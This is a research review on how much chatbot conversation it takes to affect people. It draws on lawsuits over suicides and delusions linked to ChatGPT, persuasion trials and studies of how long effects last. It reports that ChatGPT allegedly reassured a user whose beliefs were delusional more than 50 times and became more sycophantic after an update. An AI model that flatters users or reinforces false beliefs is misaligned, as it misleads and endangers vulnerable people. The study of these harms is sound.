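The lawsuits cover fewer people but contain more detail about timing. According to the complaints in three of the best-documented cases, the person used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks for months or years, and then their use rose steeply over a few weeks or months.

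Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and started to discuss his feelings with it late that autumn. By March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on it, often until after 2 a.m.

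The complaint contains two figures for his daily messages. In one passage, the lawyers write that he went from a few dozen "chats" a day in January to more than 300 by April. In another, they write that he and the chatbot exchanged more than 650 messages a day. They don't define a chat or explain the difference, but the figures are consistent if a chat is one message and its reply, since 325 of those pairs make 650 messages. A chat is unlikely to mean a whole conversation, because 300 conversations in 3.7 hours would average about 45 seconds each.

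The lawyers also cite OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of risk. It flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. Overall use grew about as fast as the number of flagged messages. If "a few dozen" means about 36 turns a day, both rose roughly eightfold, and the share of turns flagged stayed near 1%. The weekly count alone therefore doesn't show that the conversations were becoming darker. The passages the lawyers quote are better evidence, since he describes several suicide attempts in March.

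Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, had used ChatGPT since 2023. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* on his behalf alleges that he sent 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, from December 2024 to March 2025. In April he began discussing theories of physics with the chatbot, and he went from 20 messages a day about code to 50 about his life, feelings and ideas.

On 18 and 19 May he sent 467 messages. On 21 and 22 May he sent 1,460, or 730 a day, at least 36 times his earlier rate. These counts include only his own messages, so each message is one turn, and those two days contain as many turns as 200 average trial conversations. His mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May, and he spent 63 days in hospital between then and late August.

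By 18 May, Irwin had told his mother that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. The busiest two days came after that, so they can't explain how the belief began. If he sent 50 messages a day from the start of April, he would have had about 2,400 turns before he told her, more than in 300 trial conversations but spread over nearly seven weeks. The burst of messages that followed may have strengthened the belief, or it may have been a symptom of the mania that doctors recorded a few days later.

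Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, had a shorter and more intensive series of conversations. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi, and over the following weeks he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case, he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day.

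*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, also gives 300 hours over 21 days. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) adds that the exchange ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who is outside the lawsuit, studied the chats in full. The matching figures probably all come from Brooks's own chat history, so they do not independently confirm one another.

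Brooks's case shows how much a comparison depends on the unit. In the 2026 trials, a typical conversation with the unrestricted AI lasted about 14 minutes, during which it wrote about 1,900 words. Brooks had the equivalent of nearly 1,300 such conversations if measured by time, but about 500 if measured by words. He may have spent many of those hours on things other than reading replies, such as running code and writing to government agencies.

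Brooks continued to have doubts as the hours added up. His lawyers count more than 50 times in four weeks when he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and each time it reassured him. Even after several hundred hours, contrary information from another source could still change his mind. He began to give up the belief after he described the discovery to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

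Irwin's and Brooks's use rose sharply in April and May 2025. The lawyers link this to changes in the product. In April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and released an update that it called noticeably more sycophantic and then withdrew. If the lawyers are right, the flattery intensified as the dose increased, so the effects of flattery and dose can't be separated in these two cases.

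### Cases filed in 2026

The newer lawsuits cover a wider range of durations but include few message counts. Austin Gordon's mother sued OpenAI in January 2026 after he died by suicide at 40. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports from court documents and an interview with Gordon's former partner that he had used ChatGPT since early 2023, at first for silly stories and private jokes. By late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other. CBS News dates one of the last exchanges in the lawsuit to late October 2025.

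His exposure therefore lasted more than two and a half years if counted from his first message, or about one year if counted from the nicknames. The 59-page complaint describes years of conversation, but the press accounts don't give a number of messages or hours. Other cases had a much shorter harmful period. Cole also mentions a 17-year-old who, his father alleges, talked to ChatGPT about suicide for a month before his death.

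In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems who died by suicide. His father attributes the change in him to "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months".

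Habib's case may have involved a small dose, which would be evidence against the idea that only thousands of messages can do harm. But the father's phrase doesn't measure his son's use, and one of the family's lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations. Parents may not know how often a child used a chatbot, and a single conversation can be very long, like the one with 5,067 messages. The number of turns in Habib's chat history would show whether the dose was small.

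### Trials and cases compared

The heaviest user in the logs had about 56,000 turns, while Habib may have had only a few conversations. These cases therefore don't show how much conversation it takes for harm to begin.

The experiments involved far less conversation than most of the cases. Even the trials with repeated sessions are closer in length to a single conversation than to the logs. The four sessions in *Talk2AI* came to 40 turns, while the median user in the logs had about 5,600. A seven-turn conversation every weekday for four weeks would add up to 140 turns, or 2.5% of that user's total.

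The table compares the doses. A dash means the sources above give no figure. For the logs, the sessions column shows the number of separate conversations instead of sittings. The figures for Raine and Irwin are peak or near-peak rates, not totals.

| Trial or case | Kind of source | Turns | Time | Sessions | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (average) | Trial | 7 | 9 minutes | 1 | One sitting |
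| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (median, opinion experiments) | Trial | 6 | 14 minutes | 1 | One sitting |
| Frantzi and colleagues (average, spoken) | Trial | 16 | 10 minutes | 1 | One sitting |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Trial | 40 | – | 4 | 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues (repeated-use group) | Trial | – | – | About 20 | 4 weeks |
| Moore and colleagues, middle-ranked user | Research on logs | About 5,600 | – | 356 conversations | 801 days |
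| Moore and colleagues, heaviest user | Research on logs | About 56,000 | – | 984 conversations | 583 days |
| Raine | Court allegation | Over 300 a day by April 2025 | 3.7 hours a day by March 2025 | – | About 7 months |
| Irwin | Court allegation | 1,460 in the busiest 48 hours | – | – | About 8 weeks from the first physics projects to hospital |
| Brooks | Court allegation and press | – | Over 300 hours | – | 21 days |
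| Gordon | Press, partly from court documents | – | – | – | Over 2.5 years |
| Habib | Plaintiffs' lawyers, quoting the father | – | – | "A few conversations" | 3 months |

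## How much of the effect remains after one conversation

Most people in the crisis cases had many conversations with a chatbot, hours or days apart. Their combined effect depends partly on retention, the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure later. Ten conversations move a person no further than one if each effect disappears before the next conversation starts, but they could move the person ten times as far if the full effect lasts, unless the person reaches the end of the scale first.

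In trials on political questions, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the effect remained after a month or so, and about a seventh after ten months. In a trial on conspiracy theories, almost all of the effect remained after two months.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The share of the immediate effect that remained was 36% in one set of conversations and 42% in the other. GPT-4o had initially moved opinion by about 9 percentage points, so 3 or 4 points remained.

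Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, report a similar share for the US presidential election of 2024. Their participants talked for about eight minutes to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. More than a month later, 84% of them answered the same questions again. The researchers estimated retention with a regression:

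change after a month = b₀ + b₁ × immediate change + b₂ × first rating

b₁ is 1 if none of the effect has faded and 0 if all of it has. For preference between the candidates, b₁ was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44), so about a third of the effect remained. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who did not return had lost the whole effect.

Lin and colleagues chose this method because it detects small lasting effects better than comparing the two groups at follow-up. In their simulations it found a significant effect 85% of the time, against 41% for the group comparison. But with this method, careless answers can look like persuasion. Suppose someone whose settled preference is 70 out of 100 clicks 60 by mistake before the conversation, then 70 afterwards and again a month later. The calculation gives ten points of lasting change, although the conversation had no effect.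 Including the first rating in the regression doesn't fully remove this error. The simulations couldn't reveal it because they treated every change between the first two ratings as an effect of the conversation.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. It gave a remaining share of 26%, but that estimate was too imprecise to differ significantly from zero. The estimate of a third may therefore be somewhat too high. Either way, the lasting effect was small. The researchers estimated it at about 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

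The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people, about two thirds of the original participants, who had discussed UK policies five to ten months earlier (median ten). Among those who returned, the AI had initially moved opinion by 12.9 pp, and 1.9 pp of this remained (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

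The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the interval is wide, consistent with retention of 3% to 26%. Still, a measurable difference after most of a year is surprising for a conversation of about 14 minutes. Participants who were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear are unlikely to have continued for that long.

In the donation experiment, where the AI had raised giving by 21 pence out of £1, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give. The researchers found no detectable effect of either the AI or the professional fundraisers, but a small effect could have remained. If 14% of the original effect had lasted, as with opinions, people who had talked to the AI would have given about 3 pence more than the control group. The original estimate had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence, so a follow-up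 with no more people than the first survey would probably have missed a 3 pence difference.

Changes in feelings about other people may fade even faster than changes in opinions about policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers assigned 1,104 Democrats to a five-minute chat about either how Republicans think about environmental policy or cats and dogs. The political chat made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded within a week. The small effect that remained was mainly among the most extreme partisans.

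### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a very different pattern in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this account and tried to talk each person out of the belief in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the AI about something else.

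In the first of the two experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did, on a 100-point scale. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +2.3, so any decay was probably small. Even if the 14% of people who didn't complete the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

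In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about errors in its data. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers' code had not applied the rules for screening participants consistently with the article, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

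In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still states that the effect remained two months later, a finding based only on the first experiment. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, but doesn't mention whether these included a two-month follow-up.

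### Moral judgments after two weeks

Two small studies from 2026 suggest that changes in moral judgment also last for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

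Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating dropped from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it had argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. The differences between the second and third ratings were not significant, although the researchers describe the effect as growing stronger. A modest overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared by the follow-up.

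The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed towards the middle. Chance also moves ratings that way, since someone who gives an unusually harsh rating once will tend to give a milder one next time. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out, but the average rating in the control scenarios started near the midpoint, so a drift towards the middle would hardly have changed it.

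In the second study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from fixed moral rules, and the other argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall. Participants had about 49 exchanges each, a dose seven times the average in the 2025 political trials.

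The effects Lyu and colleagues measured seem to have decayed more over two weeks than the slight amount they describe. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their tendency to follow moral rules and by 0.98 in their tendency to weigh consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so 59% and 74% remained. If the loss continued at the same rate, about a third to a half would remain after a month, similar to the share that remained in the political trials.

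A third study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), reports no decay. It tested, with 400 participants, whether a dialogue with AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days the effect was 1.02 times its original size, but the interval around the change included a loss of nearly half the effect, so the result is compatible with moderate decay.

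### How far the results disagree

The follow-ups took place at different times, so the last column provides a single benchmark for comparison. It shows how much of the effect would be left if 40% of it survived each month, roughly the rate in the 2025 trial. The shares for Lyu and colleagues come from the differences between their two groups.

| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share left | Share left at 40% a month |
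|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards opponents | 1 week | Less than half | 81% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral principles | 2 weeks | 59–74% | 65% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | No significant loss | 65% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% | 65% |
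| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | 40% |
| Lin and colleagues | Choice of candidate | Over 1 month | 25–34% | Under 40% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies | 10 months (median) | 14% | 0.01% |

The two-week studies conflict with the political trials less than their titles suggest. At the benchmark rate, about 65% of an effect would remain after two weeks, and a study with 47 participants is too small to reliably distinguish 65% from 100%. The conspiracy result does conflict with the trials. If only 40% of the effect had carried over each month, fewer than 3 of the 16.8 points would have been left after two months, and the researchers would easily have noticed such a large loss.

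### Why some changes may last longer than others

One possible reason is what people hear afterwards. Someone who changes their mind about immigration or a presidential candidate will soon hear the opposing case again in the news or from friends, while someone who gives up a theory about the moon landings may not hear another argument for it for months. If so, retention depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the conversation, and it could be unusually high for a user who talks to few people besides the chatbot. The trials did not test this.

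The conspiracy trial also dealt with factual claims, and the AI answered the specific evidence each person gave for believing them. Someone who learns that a document is a forgery has no particular reason to trust it again. An opinion on taxation, however, depends on how someone weighs many considerations, and their old priorities may return as they forget individual arguments.

It may also be easier to create lasting doubt than lasting conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 made participants less confident in their political beliefs but couldn't make them more confident, and the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. In the crisis cases, people became more certain of something false, whereas Costello and colleagues measured how long people went on doubting a conspiracy theory. A false belief acquired from a chatbot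 may last for more or less time than that doubt.

Even on a single topic, how long the effect lasts may depend on the type of argument. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the attitude changes remained after a week, but only those produced by arguments in story form remained after seven weeks. In the 2025 Hackenburg trials, chatbots instructed to tell stories were slightly less persuasive than those given a basic instruction to persuade. The type of argument that persuades most in a ten-minute trial may therefore not have the longest-lasting effect.

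Some of the apparent retention in the moral studies may come from participants remembering and repeating their earlier answers. They discussed particular scenarios, judged them, and judged the same scenarios again two weeks later. A question about a new scenario would have been a better test of whether their values had changed.

### What retention implies for repeated sessions

A simple model shows how much retention could matter. It is an illustration, because nobody has shown that conversations with a chatbot add up in this way. Suppose that every session moves a person by the same amount, d, and that a share r of their total change survives until the next session. After the first session, the total is d. By the second, rd is left, and the new session adds another d. After the third, the total is d + rd + r²d. After n sessions it is

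total = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d ÷ (1 − r). At that point the person loses as much during each break as they gain in the next session, so further sessions only maintain the change.

The value of r depends on the length of the break. If 40% of the effect remains after 30 days, then 0.4^(7/30), or about 0.81, remains after a week, and 0.4^(1/30), or about 0.97, remains after a day. The last column uses the average effect in the 2025 trials, 9.4 pp, for d.

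| Schedule | Share surviving to the next session | Ceiling | Ceiling if d is 9.4 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.40 | 1.7d | 16 pp |
| Weekly | 0.81 | 5.2d | 49 pp |
| Daily | 0.97 | 33d | 312 pp |

Weekly sessions eventually move a person about five times as far as one conversation does, while monthly sessions never move them much further than one conversation. With weekly sessions, 90% of the total shift happens within 11 weeks. Even if little of the effect remains at a one-month follow-up, it can therefore build up substantially when sessions are closer together.

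### Why the decay rate is uncertain

The model assumes that the effect shrinks by a constant share each month, which doesn't fit the political results. If 40% of the effect survived each month, one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, far too little to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained, which would require 82% to survive each month. Even the bottom of their interval, 3%, would require about 70%.

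The two trials used different models and issues, which may account for some of the gap. But the figures would also fit a decay that starts fast and then slows down. For example, if 55% of each session's effect disappeared within a week and the other 45% faded slowly, with 89% of it surviving each month, 40% of the original effect would remain after one month and 14% after ten. Because the slow-fading part accumulates, this pattern would also raise the ceiling for weekly sessions from about 5d to about 17d, although approaching it would take years.

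For daily use, how much of the effect remains after one night matters most, but the earliest of these follow-ups came after a week. The figure of 0.97 depends on the loss being spread evenly over the month. If most of the loss happens on the first day, much less of the effect will be left when the user returns the next morning.

Retention, like the immediate effect, is an average, so 40% retention could mean that four people in ten keep the whole change and the other six keep none. Repeated sessions would then do very little to most users, but in the model, the effect on the rest could grow without limit. This pattern would look more like the crisis cases, where a few people changed dramatically.

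### Why later sessions must add less than the first

Like a straight dose-response line, the 312 pp ceiling for daily use exceeds what the scale allows, since it stops at 100. Someone who started at 50 and gained 9.4 pp a day would reach 100 on the sixth day. The conspiracy result has the same problem even without daily use. With full retention, each session would lower belief by 16.8 points. The reported percentages imply an average starting belief of about 82, so the fifth conversation would push it below zero. At some point, later sessions must therefore have less effect than the first.

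The total effect depends heavily on how much less each later session adds. Suppose each session moves a person by the same share of the remaining distance to 100. A first session that moves someone from 50 to 59.4 covers about 19% of that distance. At that rate, if people retain 40% of the change each month, daily sessions would eventually produce a change of about 44 pp and weekly sessions about 27 pp.

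Suppose instead that the chatbot made its best arguments in the first session. Later sessions only remind the person of those arguments. Each one restores whatever part of the effect has faded since the last, so the total effect never exceeds 9.4 pp, however often they talk.

Both versions have the same first-session effect and the same retention, so researchers could not distinguish them using a trial with one conversation and one follow-up. After months of daily use, one version predicts a change nearly five times as large as the other. To find out which is more accurate, researchers have to measure how much the second, fifth and twentieth sessions add.

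## What research on repeated messages and sessions found before chatbots

Long before chatbots, psychologists measured how much a fifth or tenth exposure to a message adds to its effect. They repeated trivia statements, advertisements and recorded speeches. Two political scientists also paid people to watch a different news channel for a month. Later exposures usually added less than the first, and sometimes undid part of the gain. Psychotherapy research is the closest comparison to repeated chatbot sessions because therapy involves conversation, but patients often decide how many sessions to attend, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

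### Repeated claims

People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The most common explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations.

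Almost all of these experiments used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used up to 27. In their second experiment, 57 Americans aged 18 to 35 spent more than an hour rating how interesting they found trivia statements. Each person saw some statements once and others 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

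| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating | Change per additional viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.07 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.02 |

The first viewing raised the rating about as much as the next 26 combined, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 viewings were not statistically significant. The first experiment, with 51 people and up to nine viewings, had a similar result. One viewing raised the rating by 0.51 points, and the next eight added 0.42 in total.

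Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, the same shape that fitted the number of claims in the 2026 persuasion experiments. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of viewings adds the same amount, but in the table each doubling added about 0.16 points between 1 and 9 viewings and only about 0.06 between 9 and 27. Belief may therefore level off sooner than a logarithmic curve would, although 57 people are too few to be sure.

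In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel studied repetition in daily life rather than in a single sitting. They sent 435 people five text messages a day for 15 days, each containing a true or false trivia statement, and asked how interesting the statement was. In a final survey, participants judged the truth of ten of the statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the survey itself.

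Each doubling of the number of viewings raised belief in a statement by roughly 0.2 points on a six-point scale, so going from one viewing to two had about the same effect as going from 8 to 16. False statements gained as much as true ones. Seeing a statement 16 times instead of once raised its rating by close to 0.93 points, the average gap between true and false statements.

Fazio and colleagues also varied the schedule, sending some statements on consecutive days just before the survey and others every two, four or eight days. The spacing had no detectable effect on belief. But even the tighter schedule allowed a night's sleep between messages, so it doesn't resemble the hypothetical Anna's 100 turns in one night. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The trajectory of truth*, tested shorter gaps with a single repetition. According to Fazio and colleagues' summary, the effect of repetition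 was largest when the second exposure came within minutes and smaller when it came days or weeks later.

### Repeated arguments

*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) tested a message that participants could resist, unlike obscure trivia, which most people have no stake in and no reason to argue with. In the second of its two experiments, 193 students listened over headphones to an argument for spending more on their university. One version said that tuition would stay the same, and the other said that it would rise by $70 a quarter. The students heard the message one, three or five times in succession, then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale.

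For both versions, agreement was highest after three hearings and lower after five. Cacioppo and Petty gave the students three minutes to list what they had thought while listening. Objections became less common with moderate repetition and more common with further repetition, while thoughts about unrelated things increased throughout.

Cacioppo and Petty proposed that people go through two stages as a message is repeated. At first, hearing it again gives them a chance to think the arguments through and see their merits. Once they have done so, they become bored or feel pressured, and start to find fault with the message or let their minds wander. The number of arguments a student could recall had almost no relation to how much they agreed, so what students thought about the arguments seems to have mattered more than how many they remembered.

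Hearing a message five times in a row is extreme, and boredom would probably set in later if the hearings were days apart. The second stage can also begin when a claim is repeated within a single text. In an earlier study that Hassan and Barber describe, a newspaper interview contained the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which worked against the gain.

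Repeating a message seems to make people think harder about it when the topic matters to them. *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (Claypool, Mackie and colleagues, 2004) found that repetition made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments when the topic affected them personally, and less sensitive when it didn't. If that applies to chatbots, people who discuss their own discovery for weeks should get better at spotting weak arguments for it.

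Advertisers call the rise in an advertisement's effect with repetition "wear-in" and the later decline "wear-out". Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend in which attitudes to a product improved over about ten exposures to an advertisement and then worsened. The turning point for a speech came earlier, at three hearings, but the effect also rose and then fell.

A more recent experiment did not find this pattern. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, researchers varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the message and resist it more. They had no effect on attitudes or on how tired people were of the message, and most reactions showed no detectable trend over time. Because the advertisements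 never changed attitudes, they had no persuasive effect that could fade, so the experiment isn't strong evidence against wear-out.

### A month of a different news channel

The experiments above repeated a few sentences or a few minutes of material. For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed what people watched for nearly four weeks.

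Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and very little of its more liberal rival CNN. According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week. All of them were willing to watch CNN for money. The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN from 31 August to 25 September 2020, shortly before a presidential election.

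To check that people were watching, the researchers quizzed them about the programmes and paid only for correct answers. They reported an average score of 12.4 out of 15 in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Viewers in the paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, or more than 20 hours in total. That is over 130 times as long as the nine-minute conversation in the 2025 persuasion trials.

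Three days after the payments ended, the paid group differed from the control group on many of the topics that the two channels had covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that CNN watchers were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US, 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change barely changed, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

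CNN watchers also became more doubtful that Fox would report something bad about Trump. Watching more than 20 hours of CNN, which they distrusted, changed some of their beliefs but did not make them like CNN any better or trust it.

Two months later, most of them were watching Fox again. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) quotes Broockman and Kalla as writing that the effects had "largely receded". Kalla described the later data to Yale Alumni Magazine as inconclusive, so it is uncertain how much of the effect lasted.

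These effects aren't directly comparable to the much larger 9.4 pp effect of a short chatbot conversation. The chatbot argued for a single position, while CNN broadcast general news to a national audience, most of whom were not Fox viewers. The paid group also watched less Fox, so the experiment measured the combined effect of watching more CNN and less Fox. Since everyone in the paid group received the same offer, the experiment can't show whether the fourth week added less than the first.

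Broockman and Kalla argue that regular viewing "replenishes" partisan beliefs, which would explain why the effect faded once people returned to their usual channel. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is like the regular Fox viewer, whose main source keeps renewing the same beliefs. How quickly CNN's influence faded is therefore a poor guide to how long a chatbot's influence would last while the person keeps using it. It may be a better guide to what happens when they stop and spend time with other people again.

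### Why few experiments compare one exposure with two

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), by Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, tested what a second exposure adds by giving some people one political article and others two. The political articles were short pieces from Fox News and MSNBC about legalising marijuana. Participants took two surveys a week apart. In the part of the experiment that measured accumulation, the researchers randomly assigned each person either a political article or one about grocery shopping each week.

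The experiment found no reliable evidence that reading two political articles persuaded people more than reading one. But the 1,194 people in this part of the experiment were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each, so the estimates were extremely imprecise. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from almost six times the effect of one to nearly five times the effect of one in the opposite direction.

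Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a proper test would need. Even if the second article added as much as the first, an experiment with only three groups would need 11,028 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one with all nine combinations would need 33,083. If the second article added half as much, each experiment would need about four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The researchers conclude that most social scientists couldn't afford such an experiment.

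Their estimate is less discouraging for chatbot research, because a conversation could have a larger effect than a single Fox article, which moved attitudes by only about 0.14 standard deviations. If the effect were twice as large, the three-group experiment would need about 2,800 people, and if it were three times as large, about 1,200. Trials of that size are expensive but possible if most participants return for the second session. The 2025 persuasion experiments were many times larger.

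The earlier studies that Baum and colleagues review disagree on whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect. In one, a second batch of like-minded partisan editorials polarised people further, though by less than the first. Another suggested that repeated exposure may have no more effect than a single exposure. Participants may also have heard a familiar argument many times before an experiment, so even their first exposure in the experiment would follow many earlier ones.

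Researchers who train people to recognise misinformation have used extra sessions, which they call boosters, to keep the effect from fading. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) found that the benefit weakened as people forgot the training, and that boosters which refreshed their memory helped it last. This resembles the version of the accumulation model in which later sessions only restore what has faded. But people who can already recognise most misinformation tricks have little left to learn, so boosters might do more for a belief that can keep getting stronger.

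### Repeated conversation in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy is the longest-studied form of repeated conversation that aims to change how someone thinks. *The dose-effect relationship in psychotherapy* (Howard, Kopta and colleagues, 1986) combined data from many earlier studies and found that the share of patients who had improved rose quickly over the first sessions and more slowly after that.

Some psychologists, including Barkham and colleagues, doubt that this flattening curve shows diminishing returns. They argue that patients and therapists usually end therapy when the patient has improved to a "good-enough level". Patients who improve fast reach that level early and leave, so the later part of the curve comes mostly from patients who improve slowly. The curve's shape therefore reflects who is still attending as well as what each session does.

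In a made-up example of the problem, two patients each want to improve by 20 points on a measure of wellbeing. Fay gains 5 points a session and stops after four sessions, while Sam gains 1 point a session and stops after 20. If Fay keeps her 20 points, their average gain is 3 points a session for the first four sessions and half a point a session after that. The average curve flattens sharply after the fourth session, although neither patient's progress slowed during treatment.

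Fay improved by 20 points over 4 sessions, and Sam improved by 20 points over 20 sessions. Every session helped both of them, and Sam would have gained only 4 points without his last 16. Someone who looked only at the final results would make a different mistake and conclude that the number of sessions makes no difference.

Even if the good-enough account is right, each session could still help an individual patient less than the last. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow each patient from session to session or assign the number of sessions at random.

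The same problem would affect a curve drawn from records of ordinary chatbot use, though the bias might differ. A therapy patient has a reason to stop once they feel better, and the therapist can suggest it. A chatbot is available at any hour, and a user who talks to it for company may have no goal that would give them a reason to stop once they reached it. The people with the most sessions might then be those who enjoy it most, those who are getting worse, or both.

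### What carries over to a chatbot

A chatbot rarely repeats a sentence word for word, whereas most experiments on illusory truth do, as Pillai and Fazio point out. This may not matter much, because Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between claims repeated verbatim and claims reworded with the same meaning. Their estimate for reworded claims was larger, at 0.63 standard deviations against 0.36 for verbatim ones, but it rests on only 16 of their 366 results. A chatbot that restates a user's theory in 50 different ways could therefore make it seem truer.

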